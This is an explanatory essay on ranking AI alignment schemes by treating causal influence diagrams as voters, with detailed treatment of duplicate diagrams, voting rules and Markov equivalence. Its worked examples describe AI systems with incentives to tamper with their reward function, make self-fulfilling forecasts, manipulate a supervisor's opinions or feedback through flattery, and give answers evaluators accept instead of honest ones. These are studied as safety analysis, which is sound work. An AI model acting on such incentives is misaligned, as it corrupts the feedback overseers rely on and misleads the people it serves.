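# Counting causal diagrams as voters: duplicate diagrams, clone schemes and the ranking of alignment proposals

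## From causal diagrams to rankings of alignment schemes

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Researchers have proposed many alignment schemes, which are plans for building or training a safe system. The schemes are hard to compare, partly because they start from different assumptions about the world the system will operate in. For instance, training a system on human feedback looks fairly safe if the system cannot influence the people who give the feedback, and much less safe if it can.

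A causal influence diagram is a graph of assumptions about what an AI system can affect, what it can observe and what earns it reward. Often several diagrams are plausible, and they favour different alignment schemes. A natural response is to treat the diagrams as voters, so that each one supplies a ranking of the schemes and a voting rule combines the rankings. But unlike human voters, diagrams have no definite number, because anyone can give an idea two votes by drawing it twice or redrawing it in finer detail. Schemes can also be duplicated, since a proposal often exists in several nearly identical versions. Duplicate diagrams and duplicate schemes need different remedies, and both remedies depend on how a diagram yields a ranking.

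### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew a diagram for each of the main safety proposals of the time to make them easier to compare. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) Two of the proposals, reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, both have a system learn what a human user prefers, and they are easy to confuse in prose. The one visible difference between their diagrams is that in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning an arrow runs straight from the user's preferences to the reward, while in reward modelling the route passes through the user's feedback.

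A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no sequence of arrows leads back to its starting point. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are the choices the system makes. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are the quantities whose expected sum the system maximises, and no arrows leave them. All other nodes are chance nodes, drawn as circles. An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, usually dotted, and shows what the system can observe when it makes the choice. The graph contains no numbers, so to get a full model, the modeller must add a probability distribution or function that fixes how each chance and utility node depends on the nodes with arrows into it. The system then supplies a policy, which is a rule for choosing a decision given the observations.

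A question-answering system can be drawn as a small causal diagram with four nodes. A user submits a query (chance node), such as whether a certain company will go bankrupt within a week. The system gives an answer (decision node). A week later the world is in some state (chance node), and the system receives a reward (utility node) if the answer was correct. An information link runs from the query to the answer. Arrows run from the query, the answer and the world state to the reward, because correctness depends on all three. The last arrow runs from the answer to the world state, because people read the answer and act on it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the trouble this arrow can cause. If investors respect the system and it predicts bankruptcy, they may pull out, and the company may fail as a result, making the forecast correct.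 Without the arrow from the answer to the world state, the diagram is the one Everitt and Kumar's group drew for ordinary supervised learning, in which the correct label does not depend on the system's answer.

### The test for an instrumental control incentive

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain utility by influencing that variable. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that a graph allows such an incentive on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the example, a directed path runs from the answer through the world state to the reward, so the system could have an incentive to influence the world state. It cannot have one to influence the query, because no directed path runs from the answer to the query.

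Both halves of the path matter. An earlier test asked only whether control over X would be worth having. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, under this test, a chess program would have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no means of doing so. The first half of the path rules out such cases.

Let E[U] be the expected utility of an optimal policy, given what the system observes. Let U(X_d) be the utility if X alone took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else proceeded as before. By the definition behind the test, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some d for which E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

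The graph leaves a lot unspecified, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the company has a 10 per cent chance of failing if the system forecasts survival.

- A forecast of failure leaves the chance at 10 per cent. Forecasting survival earns 0.9 on average, and it would still earn 0.9 if the world were as it is after the gloomier forecast. The arrow is in the graph but the numbers ignore it, and there is no incentive.
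- A forecast of failure raises the chance to 30 per cent. Forecasting survival is still the better answer, with 0.9 against 0.3. But if the answer stays at "survives" while the world develops as it would after a forecast of failure, the average reward drops to 0.7. By the definition there is an incentive on the world state, though a benign one, since the system does best by leaving the company alone.
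- A forecast of failure raises the chance to 95 per cent. Now the better answer is "fails", with 0.95 against 0.9, and the system profits from a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The graph is the same in all three cases, which is why the theorem uses the word "admits". A path means that at least one choice of numbers produces the incentive, though not every choice has to. Carey and colleagues prove this half of the theorem by constructing an example. They let every variable be 0 or 1, make each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all others to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, and sending a 0 through X instead would lower utility from 1 to 0. The construction works for any graph with the path, even if its numbers are unrealistic for the case at hand.

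The negative result is stronger, because without a path, no choice of numbers yields the incentive. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present. Everitt and colleagues also concede in *Agent Incentives* that their results do not help compare the strengths of different incentives. Their proof covers only diagrams with a single decision, so for a system that acts over many steps, the decision node has to represent the choice of a whole policy.

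A causal diagram that shows no incentive can still mislead. Consider a social media algorithm that selects posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the graph admits an incentive to manipulate opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, which removes the path. This repair fails if the predicted clicks already include the effect of changed opinions. One variable then acts as a proxy for another, and the algorithm may still have an incentive to manipulate opinions even though the graph shows no path.

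### How a diagram becomes a voter

The published diagrams cannot serve as voters, because each depicts a different scheme. The diagrams for reward modelling and the counterfactual oracle, for example, contain no ranking of the two. A claim about the world in which all the schemes would be deployed can rank them. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, distinguishes between a model as a theory of a world and a model as a specification of how something in it should behave. His example is a game in which the score is the sum of two dice. If the dice show 1 and 1 and the player writes down 12, the model is false as a theory of the game, but if it was meant as a specification, the player has made a mistake. A diagram of an alignment scheme combines specification and theory. Some of its arrows are design choices, such as which quantity the reward depends on, and others are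 claims about the world, such as whether a supervisor's feedback responds to what the system does.

To turn a diagram into a voter, the modeller holds the second kind of arrow fixed. These arrows express a causal hypothesis, a claim about the causal structure of the world in which the schemes operate. The modeller also chooses how finely to split the hypothesis's variables and which to omit, and these choices affect the count. The modeller then inserts each scheme into the hypothesis, applies the path test to the variables that nobody wants the system to control, and ranks the schemes by the result.

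Three schemes will serve as candidates. To make them comparable, suppose that all three are used to answer forecasting questions for people who may act on the answers.

In **reward modelling (R)**, a human supervisor gives feedback on the system's past behaviour as preferences, demonstrations or ratings. A separate model learns from this feedback what to reward and supplies the system's reward. In the diagram by Everitt and colleagues, arrows lead from past states and actions to the feedback, so there is a path from the system's actions through the feedback to its reward.

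**C, optimising the current reward function.** The system simulates the outcome of each possible plan and scores it with its current reward function, even if that function may change later. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid world where the intended task is to gather diamonds but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent visits, and the agent can also alter it directly by stepping on certain tiles. A standard reinforcement learning agent alters the function so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, and collects both. An agent that optimises its current function, and takes into account that a changed function would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and gathers rocks. Under C, the agent instead plans as though its current function will govern all its later actions, so it neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles,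 and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. It has no incentive to influence its reward function as long as the function has no direct effect on the world and scores only states of the world.

**The counterfactual oracle (O)** uses a biased coin after each query to choose between two modes. In one mode, people read the answer and the reward is always 0. In the other, nobody reads the answer, and once the truth is known, a machine gives the system a reward of 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The system therefore cannot increase its reward by influencing the world through people who read its answer.

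The voters are three hypotheses. Under H1, the system cannot influence the supervisor's feedback. This differs from the published diagram of reward modelling, which has arrows into the feedback. Under H2, the system can influence the feedback by changing what the supervisor believes. Under H1 and H2, an answer does not affect the events it forecasts. Under H3, any answer that people read changes the world, including the events it forecasts and the mind of the supervisor, who is one of the readers.

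The rankings that go with these hypotheses are stipulated, not derived from evidence about real systems. A simple rule reproduces them. It ranks schemes by the number of unwanted incentives each admits, on the feedback and on the forecast events, from fewest to most, and breaks ties by usefulness, in the order R, C, O. R can learn a task for which nobody can write a reward function. C needs a reward function that is already good, or a user who corrects it. O learns only from questions whose answers eventually become known, and part of its output goes unread.

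| Hypothesis | Unwanted incentives: R | C | O | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: the system cannot influence feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | R > C > O |
| H2: the system can influence feedback through the supervisor's beliefs | 1 | 0 | 0 | C > O > R |
| H3: any answer that people read changes the world | 2 | 1 | 0 | O > C > R |

The rule contains at least two judgements that do not follow from any theorem. The first is which incentives to list. A longer list, or weights on its entries, could reorder any row of the table, and some failures are not incentives on a variable. For example, R comes first under H1, but feedback that the system cannot manipulate may still teach it the wrong thing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback based only on behaviour is certain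 to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The system may learn to give the answers that its evaluators would accept. The second judgement is how to treat ties, which will be common because the path test returns only "possible" or "impossible".

A short literature search found no published study that uses causal diagrams as voters on alignment schemes, so the procedure has to combine existing work. The diagrams and the path test come from the work above, and the voting rules come from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective choice. Alignment researchers use that theory with people as the voters. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies it to disagreement among people who give feedback. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure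 of Alignment* (2026) does something similar with people's preferences over kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) uses graphs as ballots, but it merges the graphs that several individuals supply into one collective graph, which would give a compromise diagram instead of a ranking of schemes.

### Counting the ballots

Once each hypothesis has a ranking, standard voting rules can combine the rankings, with hypotheses as voters and schemes as candidates. Under plurality, the candidate with the most first-place votes wins. The Borda count uses the whole ranking. As *Policy Aggregation* (2024) defines it, a candidate receives one point from each voter for every candidate that voter ranks below it. A third approach compares candidates in pairs, and one beats another if more voters rank it higher. A candidate that beats every other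 is the Condorcet winner. There is at most one, and there may be none. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) gives an example in which the Borda count fails to elect the Condorcet winner.

There are several rules because none has every property one might want. Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent collective ranking. Suppose such a rule respects unanimous preferences and orders any two options based only on how the voters order those two. If there are three or more options, the rule must then copy the ranking of one particular voter.

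With one vote for each hypothesis, the example gives the following result.

| Scheme | First places | Borda points | Head-to-head |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 2 | loses to C and to O, 1–2 each |
| C | 1 | 4 | beats R and O, 2–1 each |
| O | 1 | 3 | beats R 2–1, loses to C 1–2 |

Plurality produces a three-way tie. The Borda count elects C, which is also the Condorcet winner. C ranks first only under H2, but it never ranks last, which helps it under both the Borda count and Condorcet's pairwise comparisons.

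We can test how firm this result is by changing one of the two judgements behind the rankings, before adding or removing any diagrams. Since the path test does not measure strength, a modeller might record only whether a scheme admits any incentives, not how many. R and C then tie under H3, the usefulness order puts R ahead, and the third ranking becomes O > R > C. This swap alone removes the Condorcet winner, because R now beats C, C beats O and O beats R, each by two votes to one. Every scheme also has three Borda points.

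Alternatively, the modeller might return to counting incentives but allow ties, giving each scheme half a Borda point for every scheme it ties with. The totals are then 4.5 for O, 3.5 for C and 1 for R. O also wins both of its head-to-head comparisons, by one to nothing against C and by two to nothing against R, with the remaining votes tied. It wins because, as the table of incentives shows, it admits no more unwanted incentives than either rival under any of the three hypotheses. C won the original count because of the tie-break, which reflected a view about usefulness. The rest of the example uses the strict rankings, with C as the initial winner.

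## What happens when a diagram is copied

Scheme C won the vote when each hypothesis had exactly one diagram. Suppose the modeller now adds detail to the diagram of H1, the hypothesis that the system cannot influence the supervisor's feedback. Between the supervisor's preferences and the feedback, the modeller could add a variable for the judgement the supervisor forms before writing anything down. Between the forecast events and the reward, the modeller could add a variable for the news report that makes the outcome known. Both variables are optional, so there are four ways to draw H1: with neither, only the first, only the second, or both.

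All four diagrams give the same ranking, R > C > O. Adding a variable in the middle of an arrow neither opens nor closes a route between the variables at its ends, so the path test finds the same unwanted incentives in each diagram. But if every diagram gets a vote, H1 now has four votes, while H2 and H3 still have one each.

| Diagrams of H1 | Plurality | Borda points (R, C, O) | R head-to-head against C, and against O |
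|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | three-way tie | 2, 4, 3: C wins | loses 1–2 |
| 2 | R wins | 4, 5, 3: C wins | ties 2–2 |
| 3 | R wins | 6, 6, 3: R and C tie | wins 3–2 |
| 4 | R wins | 8, 7, 3: R wins | wins 4–2 |

With four diagrams of H1, R has four of the six first places, the most Borda points and a majority over each rival. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, and any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner must choose it. Borda is the last rule to elect R because C, in second place, gets a point from every diagram of H1. With k diagrams of H1, R has 2k points and C has k + 3, so R wins when k exceeds 3.

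The modeller could just as well have drawn H3 in detail. With four diagrams of H3 and one each of H1 and H2, O wins with 9 Borda points, against 7 for C and 2 for R, and it beats C by 4–2 and R by 5–1. Each scheme comes first under one of the hypotheses, so the modeller can make any of the three win by choosing which hypothesis to draw in detail. The duplication can also be accidental, for instance if researchers have studied one hypothesis for longer and published more diagrams of it.

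The number of diagrams can grow quickly, since n optional variables give 2ⁿ of them. With five such variables, H1 would have 32 of 34 votes. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes the same effect in social media feeds. If every post has an equal chance of appearing, an attacker who adds ℓ similar messages to a feed of s posts gets a share of ℓ/(s + ℓ), which approaches 1 as ℓ grows.

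### Why independence of clones does not help

Voting theory has a well-known safeguard against duplicates, but it applies to candidates. Tideman's *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987) calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two of them or tied with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone from the ballot, while keeping the same voters, never changes whether the winner comes from the group or which outsider wins.

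By this definition C and O are clones, because R is first or last in each of the three rankings. With one diagram per hypothesis, C beats R by 2–1, whether or not O is on the ballot. With four diagrams of H1, R beats C by 4–2, with or without O. Majority comparison therefore passes Tideman's test on both lists of diagrams, even though the lists have different winners, because the test varies only the candidates and keeps the voters fixed.

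Another of Tideman's properties, homogeneity, does concern the number of voters. A rule is homogeneous if repeating the whole set of rankings any number of times leaves the winners unchanged. If all three hypotheses had two diagrams each, for example, C would still win, with 8 Borda points to 6 for O and 4 for R. Tideman notes that all the rules he examined are homogeneous, including plurality and Borda. Ranked pairs, the rule he proposed, settles pairwise contests in order of the size of their majorities, and the later Schulze rule compares chains of pairwise majorities. Both are homogeneous because doubling every majority does not change which is larger.

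Under a homogeneous rule, the result depends only on the fraction of voters with each ranking. Copying every diagram equally often keeps the fractions at one third each. Copying only H1 changes them to two thirds, one sixth and one sixth, so the result may change even under a homogeneous rule. Drawing every hypothesis in the same number of versions would help, but there is no reason to expect each hypothesis to have the same number of optional variables.

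### What a rule can do if it sees only the rankings

One option is a voting rule that ignores copies without any help from the modeller. If a rule is anonymous, meaning that it treats all voters alike, its result can depend only on the number of voters with each ranking. If adding a copy of an existing ballot also never changes the result, the result can depend only on which rankings occur at least once.

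With two schemes, A and B, this leaves only three cases: all diagrams prefer A, all prefer B, or both rankings occur. In the last case, swapping the names of A and B gives the same list, so a neutral rule (one that treats the schemes alike) must declare a tie, even if 999 diagrams prefer A and one prefers B.

Three schemes allow six rankings and so more possible lists. A modeller could, for example, delete repeated rankings and apply the Borda count to the rest. In the running example this restores C as the winner, however many times someone draws H1. But the method has two serious flaws:

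- It merges hypotheses that have nothing in common except their ranking. If a fourth hypothesis, causally unrelated to H1, also gave R > C > O, it would have no effect on the vote.
- A near-copy still gets a full vote. Suppose one version of H1 includes an extra variable that gives C an unwanted incentive, so that its ranking is R > O > C. The list then has four rankings, and every scheme has 4 Borda points.

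### Rules for voters with several accounts

Researchers have studied a similar problem in online voting, where one person can open several accounts. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting more than one vote. Majority rule fails this test. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of one voter who prefers A and two who prefer B. The first voter can win by opening two more accounts. Picking one voter at random and following that voter's ranking also fails, because extra accounts raise a person's chance of being picked. In the running example, four diagrams instead of one would raise H1's chance from one third to two thirds.

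The people who draw the diagrams may prefer a particular result. A modeller who favours R and adds diagrams of H1 is in the same position as a voter with several accounts.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, use a weak form of false-name-proofness, in which the extra votes are exact copies of the first. They add a participation condition, which says that no voter does better by abstaining. Together, the two conditions imply that adding a copy never changes the result. False-name-proofness means that the original voter finds the result without the copy at least as good as the result with it. Participation means that a voter with the same preferences finds the result with the copy at least as good as the result without it. Since the rankings contain no ties, the two results must be the same. They then show that any such rule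 is anonymous. If voters may submit any strict ranking and the rule must always pick a single winner without using chance, it cannot also be neutral.

Allowing chance helps only a little. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, considers randomised rules that treat voters and candidates alike, satisfy participation and are false-name-proof even when the extra votes differ from the first. Each such rule ignores the ballots with some fixed probability and picks any candidate at random. Otherwise it draws two candidates at random, elects the one all voters prefer if they agree, and tosses a coin between them if they do not.

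In the running example, the diagrams disagree about every pair of schemes. The rule therefore always ends in a random choice, and R, C and O each win with probability one third, the same as if there were no diagrams. Without H3, the two remaining diagrams would agree that C is better than O. If the rule never ignores the ballots, C would then win with probability one half and R with one third. O would still win with probability one sixth, even though both diagrams rank C above it.

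The first of two ways to leave more room for choice is to make extra votes costly. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) study votes between two alternatives where each person's first vote is free, each further vote costs c, and getting one's favourite is worth 1. Their best rule always elects a unanimous choice. If both alternatives have votes, it elects the leader with probability ½ + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1. If preferences are drawn independently, the probability that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, because the lead usually becomes large enough to make the leader certain to win.

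This probably does not help with diagrams. Each new optional variable doubles the number of diagrams available, so the cost c of an extra one is close to zero. The 4–2 majority for R over C would elect R with probability 0.8 if c were 0.15, but only 0.52 if c were 0.01. The good result also disappears if voters can share the cost of extra votes. In very large electorates, with c = 0.1 and between one third and two thirds of voters preferring A, Wagman and Conitzer's best rule for that case goes against the majority at least 40 per cent of the time.

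The second way is to restrict the preferences voters may have. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) studies single-peaked preferences, where the candidates lie along a line and, on either side of a voter's favourite, the voter likes candidates less the further away they are. It also considers candidates arranged in a tree. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019) confirms that for single-peaked preferences on any tree, there is a false-name-proof rule that never picks an outcome if another would be better for some voters and worse for none.

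An example is the target rule, which fixes one candidate in advance as the target. On a line, the target wins unless all the voters' favourites lie on the same side of it, in which case the favourite nearest to the target wins. Copying a voter doesn't change the winner, because only the outermost favourites matter. The three rankings in the running example are single-peaked along the line R–C–O, so the rule would work here. But each scheme is some hypothesis's favourite, so the winner is whichever scheme the modeller made the target. The rule avoids the earlier impossibility by giving up neutrality. With only two schemes, the target wins unless every diagram ranks the other scheme first.

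A modeller who only needs a shortlist can do better by using a rule that copies do not affect. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a result by Fioravanti and Massó for choosing a set of items when voters judge each item on its own merits. If a rule must be false-name-proof, give no reason to vote insincerely and allow every possible set as an outcome, then each item must require either one vote or everyone's vote. Suppose a diagram counts as a vote for a scheme if it shows no unwanted incentives under that scheme. H1 then votes for all three schemes, H2 for C and O, and H3 only for O. The shortlist contains only O if every scheme needs everyone's vote, and all three if one vote is enough. Copying a diagram changes neither list. However, a single far-fetched diagram can remove a scheme from the list when everyone's vote is needed, or keep it there when one vote is enough.

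### Diagrams are not owed equal treatment

These results all either assume that the rule treats voters alike or derive this from other conditions. Equal treatment is worth insisting on when the voters are people, because each person has a claim to an equal say. A diagram has no such claim because it is only a way of writing down a hypothesis, so counting it as a quarter of a vote wrongs nobody.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) make the same point about AI benchmarks in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. A benchmark often combines several tasks into one score for each model, and one can think of the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Adding many similar tasks would unfairly favour models that happen to be good at them. They argue that benchmarks don't inherently require equal treatment of votes, so similar tasks can share their weight. They still want tasks that are indistinguishable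 under the similarity measure to have equal weight.

Exact duplicates are easy to handle. As Berriaud and colleagues note, one can merge them or let them share their influence. If each of the four diagrams of H1 gets a quarter of a vote, the Borda points return to 2 for R, 4 for C and 3 for O, and C again beats both rivals by 2–1. The earlier argument does not rule this out, because the weights depend on which diagrams express the same hypothesis, and the ballots do not contain that information. An unrelated hypothesis with the same ranking as H1 would keep its full vote.

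If four experts independently arrive at H1, their agreement may be a reason to believe it. The modeller can account for that openly by giving H1 a higher probability, instead of letting the number of drawings raise it. Four versions of H1 that differ only in optional variables provide no such evidence.

A more serious difficulty is that whoever sets the weights gains power over the result. Someone might argue that H2 and H3 are really one hypothesis, because the system can influence the supervisor under both, and give them half a vote each. C would still win the Borda count, with 2.5 points to 2 for R and 1.5 for O. But R would win under plurality and tie with C head-to-head, so there would no longer be a Condorcet winner.

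## Deciding when two diagrams are one hypothesis

If all the diagrams of one hypothesis are to share a vote, the modeller has to know which diagrams belong together. The four drawings of H1 are an easy case, while H2 and H3 are harder. A modeller could treat two diagrams as one hypothesis if

- they are the same graph with different labels,
- they imply the same statistical independencies,
- one is a more detailed version of the other,
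- they give the same verdicts on incentives, or
- they rank the schemes in the same order.

These tests run roughly from strict to lenient, and all of them make mistakes. Some merge rival hypotheses, and others leave duplicates apart.

### The same graph with new labels

The strictest test merges two diagrams only if renaming the variables turns one into the other. For example, one modeller may write "ratings" where another writes "feedback". A computer can check whether two graphs have the same shape, but graphs with the same shape can represent different hypotheses. The chain answer → forecast events → reward has the same shape as answer → feedback → reward, but the first describes a self-fulfilling prophecy and the second a system that manipulates its supervisor. Someone therefore has to judge whether different labels stand for the same thing.

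Even then, the test merges too little. It counts the four drawings of H1 as four hypotheses because they contain different variables. It also separates diagrams that differ only in drawing choices. In their 2019 paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues draw three time steps of a decision process and note that the number is arbitrary. If the system already knows how its environment works, they leave out the information links from past states and rewards because the system needs only the current state, but they add that a diagram with those links would also be a fair representation. Under the strictest test, each of these choices could create another voter.

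### Markov equivalence

Statisticians call two causal graphs with the same variables Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independencies, facts of the form "once we know Z, learning X doesn't help us predict Y". We can't distinguish such graphs from observational data alone, however much we have. The simplest example has two variables. *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013) points out that A → B and B → A can describe the same probabilities, because P(a)P(b|a) = P(a,b) = P(b)P(a|b).

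Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, use a simple check due to Verma and Pearl. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same immoralities. The skeleton of a graph is what remains when we ignore the directions of its arrows. An immorality is a place where arrows from two variables meet at a third, with no arrow between the first two.

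With three variables there are 25 graphs but only 11 equivalence classes:

| Number of arrows | Graphs | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 11 |

Two arrows can form three skeletons, each with four possible sets of directions. If both arrows point at the middle variable, the graph has an immorality and forms its own class. The other three graphs with that skeleton are equivalent to each other. With three arrows, every pair of variables is connected, so there can be no immorality, and all six graphs fall into one class.

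Gillispie and Perlman's program counted the classes for up to ten variables. The ratio of classes to graphs falls from 0.44 with three variables to 0.268 with ten, and it seems to level off at about 0.267, or 3.75 graphs per class. More than a quarter of the classes with ten variables contain a single graph. Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, later proved that the ratio does approach a positive constant. They also proved that if we pick a graph at random, the expected size of its class stays below a fixed bound as the number of variables grows. (They quote a slightly higher average from simulations, 3.94 graphs per class.)

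These results give every graph the same chance, and most graphs have a large share of all possible arrows, while diagrams drawn by hand usually have few. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) proves that the classes of sparse graphs are much larger. If the average number of arrows per variable stays constant, the expected class size grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. This is because a sparse graph contains many reversible arrows that share no endpoints. An arrow from v to w is reversible, meaning that turning it around gives an equivalent graph, whenever v and w have the same incoming arrows apart from the one between them. Reversible arrows that share no endpoints can be turned around in any combination, so k of them give at least 2ᵏ equivalent graphs. The paper also finds exponentially large classes for random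 graphs that allow hidden common causes or feedback loops.

The counts are only a rough guide for causal influence diagrams, where some arrows have a fixed direction. No arrow may leave a utility node, for example. Still, a test based on Markov equivalence could merge many hand-drawn diagrams.

### Why one reversed arrow matters

Markov equivalence is the wrong test here because equivalent graphs can lead to different conclusions about incentives. Suppose a system gives an answer (D), a supervisor forms an opinion of it (X) and writes feedback (Y), and the system receives a reward (U).

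- Graph 1 has the arrows D → X, D → Y, X → Y and Y → U. The supervisor's opinion shapes the feedback.
- Graph 2 has the arrows D → X, D → Y, Y → X and Y → U. The supervisor writes the feedback first and then comes to believe it.

The two graphs have the same skeleton. Neither has an immorality, because whenever two arrows point to the same variable, an arrow also connects the variables they come from. The graphs are therefore Markov equivalent. But only Graph 1 has a directed path from the decision through X to the reward (D → X → Y → U). No arrow leaves X in Graph 2, so the system cannot have an instrumental control incentive on the supervisor's opinion.

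Some invented numbers show how the same data can fit both graphs. Let the reward be 1 for positive feedback and 0 for negative feedback. A flattering answer produces a favourable opinion 80 per cent of the time. The feedback is then positive with probability 0.9 if the opinion is favourable and 0.5 if it is not. This gives the following probabilities after a flattering answer:

| | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
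|---|---|---|
| Favourable opinion | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Unfavourable opinion | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Graph 2 reproduces the table exactly if feedback is positive with probability 0.82 and the supervisor then adopts a favourable opinion with probability 0.88 after positive feedback and 0.44 after negative feedback. We can choose probabilities in the same way for any other answer, so we could not tell from any record of answers, opinions and feedback which graph is right.

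Suppose a plain answer would produce a favourable opinion only half the time and would earn less, so the system flatters. To test for an incentive on the opinion, we keep the flattering answer but give the supervisor the opinion that a plain answer would have produced. In Graph 1 the chance of positive feedback falls from 0.82 to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, so there is an incentive. In Graph 2 it stays at 0.82, because the opinion doesn't affect the feedback.

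Everitt and colleagues make the same point in an appendix to *Agent Incentives*. They give pairs of diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy but different incentives. In one pair, one diagram lacks an arrow from a variable to the utility, which hides an instrumental control incentive. In another, an arrow is reversed, which hides a response incentive. A response incentive exists if every optimal policy reacts to changes in a variable. Earlier work on influence diagrams accepted weaker notions of causality, under which both diagrams in each pair are valid. Everitt and colleagues conclude that analysing incentives requires arrows that reflect the full causal structure.

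Markov equivalence is still useful for identifying arrows whose direction the data cannot settle. An experiment could settle the direction of the arrow between opinion and feedback, for instance by changing the supervisor's opinion through some other channel and checking whether the feedback changes. Until someone runs it, Graphs 1 and 2 remain separate hypotheses and must share whatever probability their class has given the data.

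The test also fails to merge obvious duplicates such as the four drawings of H1, because it compares only graphs with the same variables. In *Equivalent Causal Models*, Beckers (2020) proposes that two models with different variables are equivalent if they agree on all the "essential" causal information that their common variables can express. This covers both the arrows and how one variable's value determines another's. Comparing only common variables is a sensible start, but it may miss a disagreement about a variable that appears in only one diagram.

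### When extra detail changes nothing

The drawings of H1 differ in how much detail they show. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues explain which choices of this kind a modeller can make. An accurate diagram should have a directed path from one variable to another exactly when an outside change to the first could affect the second, and it must not imply an independence that does not hold. Within these limits, the modeller can split a variable into parts or merge several into one.

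A modeller can also leave out a variable by marginalising it, which means averaging over its possible values. The diagram of reward modelling, for example, has no node for the learned reward model. But Everitt and colleagues could not leave out the user's preferences this way. The preferences influence every piece of feedback, and without a node for them the diagram could not account for the resulting correlation between the pieces.

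In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) give two general operations for simplifying a causal graph. The first deletes a variable that has at most one child (a variable it points to). If there is a child, arrows are drawn to it from all the deleted variable's parents (the variables that pointed to the deleted one). The second merges two variables into one, which takes over all their incoming and outgoing arrows, provided the resulting graph has no cycles. They prove that these operations produce exactly those simpler graphs whose questions about interventions translate back into questions about the original graph.

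The rule deletes both optional variables of H1, because the supervisor's judgement leads only to the feedback and the news report leads only to the reward. All four drawings then become the same diagram. The rule keeps the user's preferences because they influence several pieces of feedback. This matches the exception that Everitt and colleagues found.

Deletion doesn't change the path test for the remaining variables, just as adding the two variables to H1 didn't. The same holds if a computer logs the supervisor's feedback before training, an idle refinement that turns feedback → reward into feedback → log → reward.

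However, deleting a variable also removes the verdict on it. In the social media example, where the path runs posts → opinions → clicks, the rule lets us delete the opinions if they have no other effects in the diagram. That leaves posts → clicks, which no longer shows the incentive to manipulate opinions. The modeller should therefore never delete a variable that nobody wants the system to control. The modeller should also keep the log if the system can edit it, because the new diagram then has an arrow from the decision to the log and the refinement is no longer idle.

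Variables that the system observes must also be kept. If a camera shows the system part of a room, deleting the camera image would leave an information link from the room to the decision, as if the system could see the whole room. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) studies which changes to an influence diagram are safe for working out what the system would gain from an observation. Its proof requires each decision to have exactly the same information before and after the change.

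### When extra detail changes the verdict

Merging variables is riskier than deleting them, because it can create a new path. Suppose that under H1 the supervisor finished giving feedback before the system's first answer, and now only reads the answers. A detailed diagram has an arrow from the answer to what the supervisor reads, and another from the supervisor's feedback to the reward, with no connection between the two. If we merge those two supervisor variables into a single "supervisor" node, the diagram contains the path answer → supervisor → reward, which makes H1 look like H2.

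Merging nodes preserves every path in the detailed diagram but can add false ones. So if the simpler diagram shows no path through "supervisor", there is none through any of its parts. If it does show a path, the modeller has to split the node to find out which part the path runs through, or whether the merger created it.

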